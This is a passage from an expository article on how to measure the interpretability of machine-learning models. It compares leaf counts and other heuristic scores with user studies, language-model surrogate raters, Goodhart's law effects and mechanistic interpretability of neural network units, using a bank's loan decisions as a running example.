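Using personal scores also made the models less accurate. Among the simpler housing models, the average squared error on new data was 28.9 with ML-PIE and 24.2 with size, probably because the scores guiding ML-PIE's search were noisy and kept changing.

The trained networks also show roughly how much users differ. Virgolin and colleagues had each network rank about 9,000 formulas and measured the distance between rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for a random order. Two users' rankings were 0.13 apart on average, while users' rankings were about 0.20 from the 2020 formula's ranking and 0.25 from the ranking by size. Most users therefore seem to share one notion of interpretability that size captures only partly, although a few pairs of users disagreed much more.

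The true disagreement may be larger. All the networks started from the same 2020 formula and took only the same six counts as input, so they couldn't represent any other difference between people. The variables shown to the students had names like x₅ or x₁₂ and no stated meaning, so the students couldn't object to a model's content as the neurologists did. A screenshot of the interface also shows each formula's size beneath it, which may have encouraged the students to choose by size.

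### Timing people on a few promising models

Both of these projects score a model from counts of its parts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) instead measured people's response times directly. A computer first trains many different models, without users, and keeps those above a chosen accuracy. People then do a simulation task with some of the remaining models, and a model scores better the faster they answer on average.

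To reduce the number of user studies, a statistical method called a Gaussian process predicts the response time for each untested model from the times for similar models, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next model to test is the one with the lowest predicted time minus uncertainty. For example, if tree A has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8, the values are 18 and 15, so people test B next. B's predicted time is longer, but its greater uncertainty gives it a better chance of a very short response time.

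Lage and colleagues first ran simulations that replaced users with one of four computed quantities: the average length of a path, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features in the whole model. The best model by one quantity could rank far down by another. Computing the right quantity on a few cases also led to better choices of model than computing the wrong one exactly. If the head of lending cares about response time, this favours a small test with clerks over a precise leaf count.

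They then ran the procedure with machine-learning researchers as participants. The results tended to favour different quantities on different data sets, which suggests that no single quantity will work on every data set, but they describe these results only as trends.

Measuring only time also has drawbacks, since a tree that people quickly misread would get a good score. The method also gives odd results for neural networks. Nobody can simulate a network directly, so people use a small tree that imitates it around one case. If all the nearby cases get the same prediction, the tree needs no splits, and that case gets the best possible score. A network can therefore score well because few cases lie near its decision boundary, even if it is very hard to read.

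### Building the reader into the score

In *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, Lalor and Guo (2022) propose a cognitive complexity score that accounts for who is reading but needs no user study. They distinguish reflective measures, such as response time, which change because interpretability has changed, from formative measures, such as tree depth, which describe something that makes a model more or less interpretable. Their score is formative, and they argue that such measures can explain why one model is harder to interpret than another, whereas user studies show only that it is harder.

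The score starts from a control flow graph, a diagram of the steps in a program. Any algorithm can be drawn with three structures: one step after another, a choice between steps, and a repeated step. The score can therefore cover trees, linear models and neural networks. It then draws on cognitive load theory, according to which material is hard if a learner has to hold many interacting elements in mind. What counts as one element depends on what the learner already knows. For example, someone who has learned the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, can take in the core of a linear model as a single element, while someone who hasn't has to follow every multiplication and addition.

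Lalor and Guo's score improves on Slack and colleagues' count of operations, which is the same for every reader. But somebody has to decide which ideas the clerks already know, and a wrong guess changes the score. Lalor and Guo support it with formal properties and worked examples, including one about recommender systems, but report no results from readers. The head of lending would still need to test her clerks to find out whether the score predicts how well they do.

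Knowledge also affects whether people understand a model's features. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces two questionnaires to measure this understanding, one with eight questions for numerical features and one with nine for categorical features. The questions cover whether people understand what a feature is, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. Each feature's score is the average of the answers. This addresses Freitas's objection that model size ignores what the features mean, since "income" and an unexplained column code can now receive different scores.

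Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used these scores to choose features for models that predict which phone customers will leave and which patients smoke. Each feature's score, from 1 (easy to understand) to 5 (hard), was based on the answers of 54 people. They used a standard method to select the ten most informative features, then kept the five with the lowest scores. They compared the resulting models with ones that used the five most informative features.

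| Prediction and model | Accuracy with the most informative five | Accuracy with the most understandable five | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 to 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 to 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 to 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 to 2.20 |

The lower cost is expected, because the five lowest-cost features out of ten can't have a higher total cost than any other five. The useful finding is that the models lost little accuracy. The loss will depend on the data, since an obscure feature may carry most of the information in other datasets.

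Rossberg and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the new explanations better, and their examples give some reason for doubt. One explanation includes the statement that a customer's contract category "is not Month-to-month", because the model had split each category into separate yes-or-no features. A person who understands contracts may still find that wording confusing. The scores are also self-reports, and people rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest feature in the smoking data, probably because they didn't know the units.

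### Standard metrics against people's ratings

All these projects designed something new. Most researchers who evaluate explanations without users rely on established metrics, and Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, checked whether seven of them predict what people think. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed case that would get a different decision, for example "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan". The metrics were:

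- **Sparsity:** the number of features that change.
- **Proximity:** the total size of the changes.
- **Closeness:** the distance from the changed case to the nearest real cases.
- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- **Oracle score:** how strongly two separately trained models assign the changed case to the new class.
- **Trust score:** how much nearer the changed case is to real members of the new class than to members of any other.
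- **Completeness:** how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to features that change.

The study used 85 explanations: 30 about whether mushrooms are edible, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Online, 167 participants rated 12 explanations each, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings were mostly correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

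Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score. The correlation was 0.307, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1. Part of the reason is that the correlations differed between data sets. In the mushroom data, several metrics, including sparsity and diversity, had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings. Diversity, the trust score and completeness had correlations between 0.37 and 0.52 in the obesity data. The heart disease data had no clear pattern.

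Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer changes in explanations about mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations about obesity. But on the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people had the opposite preferences. Either way, diversity correlated positively with the ratings in one data set and negatively in another, so a bank couldn't know in advance whether to raise or lower diversity.

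Combining the metrics didn't help predict users' ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of metrics with five types of predictive model and tested each on explanations it hadn't seen. Linear models had an average R² of −1.25, and random forests, the best type, averaged −0.47. An R² of zero means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average rating. The best result in the paper's detailed example, on satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, was 0.33 with three metrics. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

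The study is too small to rule out moderate correlations. With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.50, or about 0.30 when all 85 explanations were analysed together. The failure of combinations of metrics to predict users' judgements is even weaker evidence, because each predictive model was trained on only 20 to 24 explanations and used up to seven metrics.

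The explanations were also very similar. One algorithm produced all of them, people saw them in the same kind of table, and their quality scores varied little. Virgolin and colleagues' random formulas covered a much wider range of difficulty, which makes a correlation easier to find. The seven metrics might therefore still separate a terrible explanation from a good one. But researchers usually want to choose between several reasonable explanations, and the study gives little support for using the metrics that way.

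### Language models as surrogate users

Unlike a fitted formula, which uses only the counts its designers chose, a language model can read the explanation itself, including the feature names, and answer the same questions as a participant. The model takes the place of a reader here, whereas in other work researchers use language models to label the units inside neural networks.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared the answers of 14 language models with the published results of five studies of people. They adapted the original tasks to fit into a prompt and told each model to pretend to be a participant. They didn't expect the models' scores to match people's, so they checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order.

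A ranking can survive even if the scores are biased. Let μ(A) be people's average score for explanation A, and let ε(A) be the language model's error, so that its average is μ(A) + ε(A). The model is certain to put A and B in the right order if

|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|.

Suppose people rate explanation A 5.2 on average and explanation B 4.6. A model that overrates A by 1.0 and B by 0.7 gives them 6.2 and 5.3, which are much too high but in the right order. Another model overrates A by only 0.1 and B by 0.9, giving them 5.3 and 5.5. Its errors are smaller on average, but it ranks B first because it overrates B by 0.8 more than A, and people's averages differ by only 0.6. A bank can't check for this problem without knowing how people would have rated the explanations, but the example suggests that surrogates are safest when the explanations differ a lot in quality and the model isn't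 biased towards one of them.

The table shows the rank correlations with the human results, averaged over the 14 models. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Study | Task | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Say how likely one is to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learn from explained examples, then predict new cases | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Predict people's income with advice from an AI | 0.67 |
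| Model improvement | Edit training data to make a diabetes model more accurate | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Say whether one would make certain changes to get a loan | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, and all 14 models had a positive average across the five studies. But the teaching, reliance and model-improvement studies each compared only three explanations or conditions. Three items can be ranked in six orders, and half of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one, so a score of 0.5 from a single model is almost no evidence that it can predict users' judgements. Eight of the 14 models got the teaching order exactly right, which is stronger evidence because random guessing would produce two or three. Even so, language models learn from much of the same text, so their results aren't independent.

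The recourse result matters most to a bank but is the least direct. The original materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues made 200 new plans for 39 rejected applicants in the German credit data, but they did not ask people about these plans. The correlation shows only that the models' answers indicated less willingness to follow plans that required bigger changes, as people's answers had in the original study.

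In the model-improvement study, two Claude models had correlations of −0.50, and the margins of error for several others ran from −1 to 1 or close to it. The differences between people's results were small in the original study, so any ranking is fragile. An automated review of 420 of the models' responses found that 21% contradicted numbers in the prompt and 16% misused the results of earlier attempts.

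The other failure was on a second reliance task, in which participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The language models were so accurate without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers. The averages in the table exclude this task, which Kenny and colleagues report separately. The problem is likely to grow as language models improve, because a model that does well without explanations is a poor substitute for people who need them. GPT-5 mini already had the highest overall correlation (0.88), ahead of the larger GPT-5.5 (0.71) and Claude 4.8 Opus (0.61), though the margins of error overlap.

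Across 26 pairs of explanations from four of the studies, more models ranked a pair correctly when the difference between people's results was larger, with a correlation of 0.54. Surrogates are therefore most reliable for large differences, which a small test with clerks would also reveal. They tend to get small differences wrong, and the bank would need hundreds of clerks' answers to detect those.

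Asking a language model more often makes its ranking steadier but doesn't bring it closer to people's. With 100 answers per explanation, about 93% of the pairwise comparisons came out as they did in the model's own full data. Kenny and colleagues recommend using surrogates to shortlist explanations before a test with people, which seems right. None of the five studies asked people to follow a whole tree or list of rules, so the head of lending should be even more cautious.

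### What agreement on averages can hide

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, transparency and actionability (how much they help with the next step). The model played the role of an ML developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings.

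The researchers compared the language model's ratings with those of 48 participants, who rated explanations of predictions about a single phone customer. Four text explanations, each rated on eight qualities, gave 32 average ratings. The rank correlation between the participants' averages and the language model's was 0.693, and the two averages differed by 0.87 points on a typical item.

This correlation mixes two kinds of agreement. People and the language model may agree that explanations in general are clearer than they are useful, or they may agree on which explanation is better. Only the latter helps anyone choose. Suppose two explanations get these averages:

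| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Clarity of B | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Actionability of A | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Actionability of B | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The rank correlation over the four rows is 0.6, but the language model prefers the wrong explanation on both qualities.

For perceived simplicity and transparency, the language model ranked the four explanations in the same order as people did. For actionability, the correlation between its ratings and people's was −0.89, so the explanations it rated most helpful for taking the next step were mostly those that people found least helpful. These results each rest on only four explanations, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly call them exploratory. Even so, they suggest that a bank using a language model to choose explanations for refused applicants could pick ones that don't help applicants work out what to change.

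Averages also hide differences between people. A surrogate could have predicted the near-zero average for Piltaver and colleagues' two-way and three-way trees without revealing that people disagreed about them. It is not known whether having the language model play different roles captures such differences. The model gave lower ratings as an end user than as a developer, but the comparison with people pooled all the roles, so it could not show whether the model's answers as a manager, for example, match those of real managers.

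Agreement on ratings doesn't show that a surrogate can predict performance either. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the lists of ingredients higher but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them, so a surrogate that perfectly reproduced their ratings would have recommended the lists. To test whether a surrogate predicts performance, the head of lending would have to compare its predictions with her clerks' errors, ideally for each clerk and each case.

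The prompts named the type of model and the explanation method, and the language model rated logistic regression the most transparent and neural networks the least. These ratings may be based on the explanations, or they may reproduce researchers' habit of sorting models into white and black boxes by intuition. Repeating the ratings without the names would show how much of the difference comes from the names.

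## The arguments for quantitative measures and for asking users

Surrogate users are a compromise between two positions. One is that an algorithm can make models more interpretable only if it has a number to work with. The other is that only people can show whether they understand a model. Bibal and Frénay give reasons for both in their survey, and the reasons for using numbers add up to this argument:

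1. A learning algorithm that trades accuracy against interpretability needs a score for every model it considers.
2. User studies don't supply such scores.
3. Heuristic measures do, cheaply and repeatably.
4. Therefore, these algorithms have to rely on heuristic measures.

### A search with two goals

Suppose a learning algorithm has built five trees for the bank and tried them on 1,000 old applications:

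| Tree | Errors | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| P | 130 | 24 |
| Q | 134 | 9 |
| R | 138 | 12 |
| S | 150 | 5 |
| T | 210 | 2 |

The algorithm drops R because Q makes fewer errors and has fewer leaves. It keeps the other four because they are non-dominated, which means that no other tree is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. The algorithm then alters and recombines the remaining trees, scores the new ones and drops some again. In their 2020 experiments, Virgolin and colleagues used 1,000 formulas at a time and 100 rounds, so a single run needed about 100,000 scores.

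The algorithm could not have dropped R without some measure of how interpretable Q and R are, so the first premise holds for this kind of search. But the measure only has to rank Q above R, not show how much clearer Q is.

The ordering also affects which models remain. Suppose R tests income and debts, while Q tests unexplained column codes, and the clerks would find R clearer. A search guided by the clerks' judgements would keep R, but filtering by leaf count removes it before anyone at the bank sees it.

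A bank can avoid scoring every candidate model by finding the accurate ones first and then considering their interpretability, as Lage, Ross and colleagues did with response times. There may still be too many accurate models to show to people. McTavish and colleagues found an average of 12,785 nearly optimal trees for one data set.

### Whether people can supply the scores

A single survey can't guide such a search, because the search keeps producing formulas that didn't exist when people filled in the survey. Virgolin and colleagues' survey collected 2,672 answers in about 35 days. At that rate, getting ten answers for each of the 100,000 formulas in one run would take about 36 years.

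But people don't have to judge every model if their answers to a few can predict the rest. Later in 2016, Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment*, tried this with scatterplots in which a program had arranged images of handwritten digits. They showed 40 first-year students two plots at a time and asked in which one they better understood how the computer had positioned the digits. They then gave each plot a score s, a weighted sum of properties that a computer can measure, such as how well the plot keeps similar images together. The weights were chosen to fit the students' choices under the assumption that

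P(plot i preferred to plot j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a strength of e^s for each plot. Because the strength is computed from measurable properties, the formula can score plots that nobody has seen, whereas the basic version needs people to compare a plot with others first. The formula agreed with 76.4% of the choices made by students whose answers had not been used to fit the weights, compared with 71.5% for the best single property and 50% for guessing.

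An earlier paper, *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), combined several automated measures of scatterplots into one formula. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in people's responses across all the paper's data sets, but only 57% in one of them.

A search can also collect users' judgements as it runs. A run of ML-PIE scores 256 formulas in each of 50 rounds, or about 12,800 in total. Virgolin and colleagues report that users clicked at least 100 times in about half of the runs. *CoAX* (2026) instead simulates the reasoning strategies people use when they predict an AI's decisions using explanations. The results of its virtual participants correlated at 0.988 with those of real people, although this compares groups, not individuals.

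The second premise is therefore true of a single survey but not of scores fitted to people's answers. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the algorithm needs a score it can compute, which can be a leaf count or a formula based on what the bank's clerks said or did.

### What a repeatable number measures

Heuristic measures, such as a count of a decision tree's leaves, are quick to compute, and two analysts will get the same number. Finding the model with the lowest count is much harder. Rüping cites proofs that finding the smallest set of rules to cover the data is NP-hard, and that even getting within a fixed factor of the smallest decision tree is computationally hard. In practice, algorithms find small trees, but not necessarily the smallest.

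A measure may give repeatable results without measuring how well people understand a model. Billa et al. describe their counts of coefficients and nodes as bounds on the cognitive effort needed to understand a model, but they didn't test this with readers.

Studies that did involve readers have had mixed results. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings of small trees. In Liedeker and colleagues' study of counterfactual explanations, six of seven standard metrics had correlations below 0.1 with people's ratings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations that divide a prediction among the features. After allowing for the difficulty of the case and the analysts' experience, it found that no standard metric was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Analysts were less confident with sparser explanations.

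Supporters of heuristic measures can reply that a search only needs a measure that usually ranks similar models correctly, and people can check the few models left at the end. This is a good reply for small trees with the same features and display, where the evidence for counting leaves is strongest. But it works only if the measure is still reliable for the unusual models that a search can produce.

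### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The loan policy shows how this can happen to a leaf count. Let each of the conditions A, B, C and D equal 1 if the applicant meets it and 0 otherwise. A tree with the single test

A × B + C × D ≥ 1

makes the same decisions as the seven-leaf tree but has only two leaves. If an algorithm can construct its own features and gets credit only for removing leaves, it will tend to produce trees like this. The clerks still have to check the same four conditions, and now they have to do arithmetic as well. Constructed features can also be meaningless. Rüping gives the example of 0.5 times blood pressure minus 1.2 times heart rate, which a doctor would find hard to reason about. Piltaver and colleagues didn't test trees of this kind,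 so their correlation of 0.97 doesn't apply to them.

How much harm this does depends on the errors in the score. Let G be how well people understand a model, and let the score be M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The score then accounts for half of the variation in understanding, about as much as Virgolin and colleagues' formula did. A model that scores m points above average is expected to be m/2 points above average in understanding. The score therefore overstates the search's progress by a factor of two, but models with higher scores are still more understandable on average.

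*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can change when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the models with the highest scores, a higher score can then go with a lower value of G. The two-leaf tree is an example of an extreme error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes several outcomes, ranging from the goal rising to its maximum along with the score to the goal falling to its minimum. The bank can't find out which case it is in by surveying ordinary models, because extreme errors are rare among models that weren't found by searching for high scores.

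In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately inflated a score called comprehensiveness for explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision about a film review. The score is how much the model's confidence falls when those words are deleted. They added a program that reports a confidence close to zero whenever it detects missing words. This raised the score for one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89, although the model's predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. With the added program, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, while the best ordinary method without it scored 0.38. Comprehensiveness is meant to measure whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, not whether people understand it, but a measure of understanding could have similar loopholes.

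Training can also exploit a score without anyone intending it. Sparse autoencoders split a neural network's internal representation into separate features, and their training rewards using few features at a time. According to *SAEBench* (2025), this reward can produce a feature that seems to stand for "starts with S" but fails to respond to an arbitrary 5% of such words, because another feature responds to them instead.

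Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in a public ranking of systems that answer questions and pick out supporting sentences. They had 75 crowd workers rate the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones. The correlation between the official score and people's ratings was moderately positive for the early systems, but fell over time and in some cases became negative. This fits Goodhart's law, but ten systems spread over several years is a small sample. The correlation could also have fallen because the later systems had similar scores, which would leave less variation to correlate with the ratings.

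The head of lending can reduce the risk by setting a limit of, say, ten leaves and not rewarding trees with fewer. She can also ban constructed features and ask clerks who did not help fit the score to try the final few trees.

### Interpretability as a relation to a person

The argument for asking users starts from the reader:

1. Interpretability is a relation between a model and a person.
2. Heuristic measures ignore what a model's parts mean, and most of them can't compare different types of model.
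3. People can judge meaning and can compare any models they are shown.
4. Therefore, researchers should measure interpretability by testing or asking people.

The first premise is hard to deny. Schuff and colleagues point out that explaining always involves someone explaining something to someone else, and that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to a person who speaks only English. Rüping adds that people tend to find familiar things understandable. He suggests that users may do better with a familiar learning method than with a more accurate new one, because they know how to work around the familiar method's faults. The number of leaves in a decision tree can't reflect this familiarity, because it is the same for a new clerk as for one who has used the tree for ten years.

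Even if interpretability depends on the user, a computed score could still measure it. Lalor and Guo, for example, include what a group of users already knows in their score. The result needn't be specific to one person either. Schuff and colleagues argue that explanations affect similar people in similar ways, so researchers can measure an explanation's quality objectively within a suitable group. The bank could have one result for its clerks and another for its auditors.

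The second premise is true of counts of leaves, rules and coefficients, but there are exceptions. Slack and colleagues' count of operations and Molnar and colleagues' interaction strength can both compare a tree with a neural network. Rossberg and colleagues' scale gives features different scores depending on how well people understand them. Those scores come from questionnaires, however, so this exception is also evidence that a measure of meaning has to get its information from people at some point.

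### How far people's judgements reach

Asking users can show things that counts can't. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study answered both questions correctly for 64% of trees and 36% of neural networks, which directly compares two types of model. Neurologists objected to dementia rules that treated signs of illness as signs of health, a fault that counting the rules' conditions wouldn't reveal. These results still have several limitations.

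One problem with user tests is that their results depend on who takes part. In Piltaver and colleagues' hardest task, experts got 89% of answers right and students 64%. Arvan and colleagues cite a survey in which about 90% of studies of code comprehension had used students. Supporters of user tests start from the premise that interpretability is a relation to a person, so they have to accept that studies that used students measure how interpretable the code is to students.

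People also disagree with each other. The five engineers in Arvan and colleagues' study contradicted one another on 13 of 28 pairs of programs before reading each other's reasons. Some disagreements have little to do with understanding. Two students in Bibal and Frénay's study said that when they had no other preference, they chose a plot because it looked like a clock, with the 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s arranged around it. In Schuff and colleagues' study, one participant assumed every answer was wrong until the system proved otherwise, so the same rating could mean different things from different people.

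The cost of collecting answers limits how small a difference a user test can detect. The bank would need about 200 answers per tree to detect even a ten-point difference in accuracy. An algorithm can compare two leaf counts at almost no cost, but the bank can't learn from that comparison whether the difference matters to the clerks.

Finally, people can compare any two models they are shown, but the result may change with the display or the task. Slack and colleagues showed the trees as drawings but the other models as worksheets, so their study compared displays as well as models. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the kind of explanation people preferred depended on the task.

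The best defence of asking people is Rüping's argument that surveys of experts measure interpretability most directly and with the fewest assumptions. Heuristic measures have most of the same limits as surveys, but those limits are harder to see. A decision tree's leaf count also predicts understanding only for certain readers, displays and tasks, and user tests are needed to find out which ones. Rüping still considers surveys impractical, and proposes instead that the user choose a type of model or a measure of complexity and leave the rest to the algorithm.

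### Combining the two

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for quantitative measures is about what an algorithm needs during a search, while the argument for asking users is about how to find out whether people understand what the search produced.

Freitas favours pursuing several goals at once when searching for models, but wants the goals to include what the conditions mean as well as how many there are. Pazzani and colleagues' restriction on dementia rules could be turned into a score that counts the conditions experts say push the decision the wrong way. The experts would answer once, and the algorithm could use their answers for every model. The score would also have flagged the asthma rule, which was true of the data, so it is safer to have experts review flagged conditions than to delete them automatically.

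Bibal and Frénay suggest linking the two approaches more closely by using both to develop their scale from white box to black box. Fitted scores are a step towards this, but the existing ones each cover a narrow range, such as scatterplots of digits or short formulas. A single scale for trees, SVMs and neural networks would need answers about all three from the same kind of reader, and the displays used to collect those answers would still affect it.

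Until such a scale exists, the right measure depends on what the bank wants to do. To tune a tree, it can use a leaf count and correct for the count's faults at the end. To choose between a tree and a linear model, it can narrow the options with a count of operations, but the final comparison should involve clerks. Approving a model for use requires the most realistic test, because people who can follow a model may still miss its mistakes. In some of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting an inflated price.

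| Purpose | Argument that supports the measure | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning one type of model | The algorithm needs a score for every candidate | Number of leaves or rules, or a score fitted to the intended readers' answers | The search exploits errors in the score |
| Comparing types of model | People can compare models that have no parts in common | Intended readers' errors and times on the task they will do | The result reflects the displays or the readers' training more than the models |
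| Approving a model for use | Interpretability depends on who reads the model | Actual users' errors and times on realistic cases, including some the model gets wrong, and experts' objections to its content | The bank mistakes users' approval for understanding |

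## Measuring the units inside a neural network

The bank can print a decision tree or a short formula for its staff, but a large neural network has no written form that anyone could read through. Researchers usually study the network's internal representation, which is the pattern of activity inside it. They divide this pattern into units and score how well people can understand each one. A unit can be a single neuron, a combination of neurons or, in an image network, a channel, which responds to the same feature in every part of a picture.

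This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is based on the idea that people who know what each component does and how the components interact should be able to reason about the whole network (Anthropic, 2023). The first difficulty is choosing the components. Neurons are the obvious choice, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

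### Choosing the units

One possible reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives an example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each pair has a clear meaning, but neuron 1 looks confusing by itself because it fires for both cats and chairs. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

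A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such combinations, which researchers call features. Let x be the list of the neurons' activities for one input. The autoencoder computes a strength zⱼ for each feature, which is zero or positive, and then tries to rebuild x from the features:

x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Here dⱼ is the pattern of neuron activity that belongs to feature j, and c is a constant. Training minimizes

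‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at a time. In the example, a successful autoencoder would rebuild "neurons 1 and 2 active" from the single feature "cat".

Unlike neurons, the features found by a sparse autoencoder are not fixed parts of the original network, so a score for them depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several failures of sparse autoencoders, including duplicated features, features that never become active, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

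The extra step of training an autoencoder may not always be needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers, are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. But sparsity is a count of units, not a measure of whether anyone can understand them.

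Measures of units can also be divided into computed and user-based ones, but the two kinds are more alike than they are for trees. A unit has no representation that people can look at, so a researcher has to make one, usually a set of inputs that activate the unit strongly or a sentence describing them. A user test therefore scores the unit and this representation together. Some computed measures count active units, but most of those presented as measures of interpretability give a computer a test that was, or could have been, designed for people.

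### Matching images to a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest of the user tests described here. Participants saw two sets of images, nine that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing gets 50% right on average. A researcher could also show participants several images or passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and ask them to pick the odd one out.

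The study covered 767 units from nine image networks. More than 1,900 people on an online platform gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit. If 24 of 30 answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the unit's true score runs from about 63% to 90%, so the results are much better for comparing networks than for comparing two particular units.

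People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were natural photographs, and accuracy differed little between networks. The oldest network, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million. Units were no easier to understand overall in networks with more parameters or in those trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million, and the newest types of network did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. People did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, although researchers had long used such images to explain units.

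The figure of 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in a large collection of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images on two networks. When they drew the images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and was close to chance with synthetic ones. The units people found easiest in the first version were not necessarily the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

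An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. People could therefore recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly without knowing what it responds to in general. Similarly, a clerk might recognize the bank's most obvious approvals and refusals but be unable to predict its decision on a fairly good application.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether a simple computed quantity could predict people's scores, as the number of leaves does for small trees. They found no meaningful relationship between the scores and either how concentrated a unit's activity is within an image or how rarely the unit is active. The result for rarity matters for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to favor sparse activity in the hope that their features will be easier to understand.

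That hope needs to be tested directly with people. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to compare neurons with features from sparse autoencoders and similar methods. They describe these features as a promising alternative where single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns.

### Replacing the participants

Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would require over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automates the test using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity between images that its developers had tuned to match people's judgements.

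The program first computes the average similarity between each new image and the two sets of examples. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of image q to example set E, let E⁺ be the strongly activating examples, and let E⁻ be the weakly activating ones. For each image, the program computes

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the image that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

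p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))).

The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.35 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.25, Δ(q⁻) is −0.10, and the difference is 0.35. With α = 6, p is about 0.89. A larger α moves p further from 0.5 for the same difference. Zimmermann and colleagues chose α so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as people's scores, using only 5% of the units that people had already judged.

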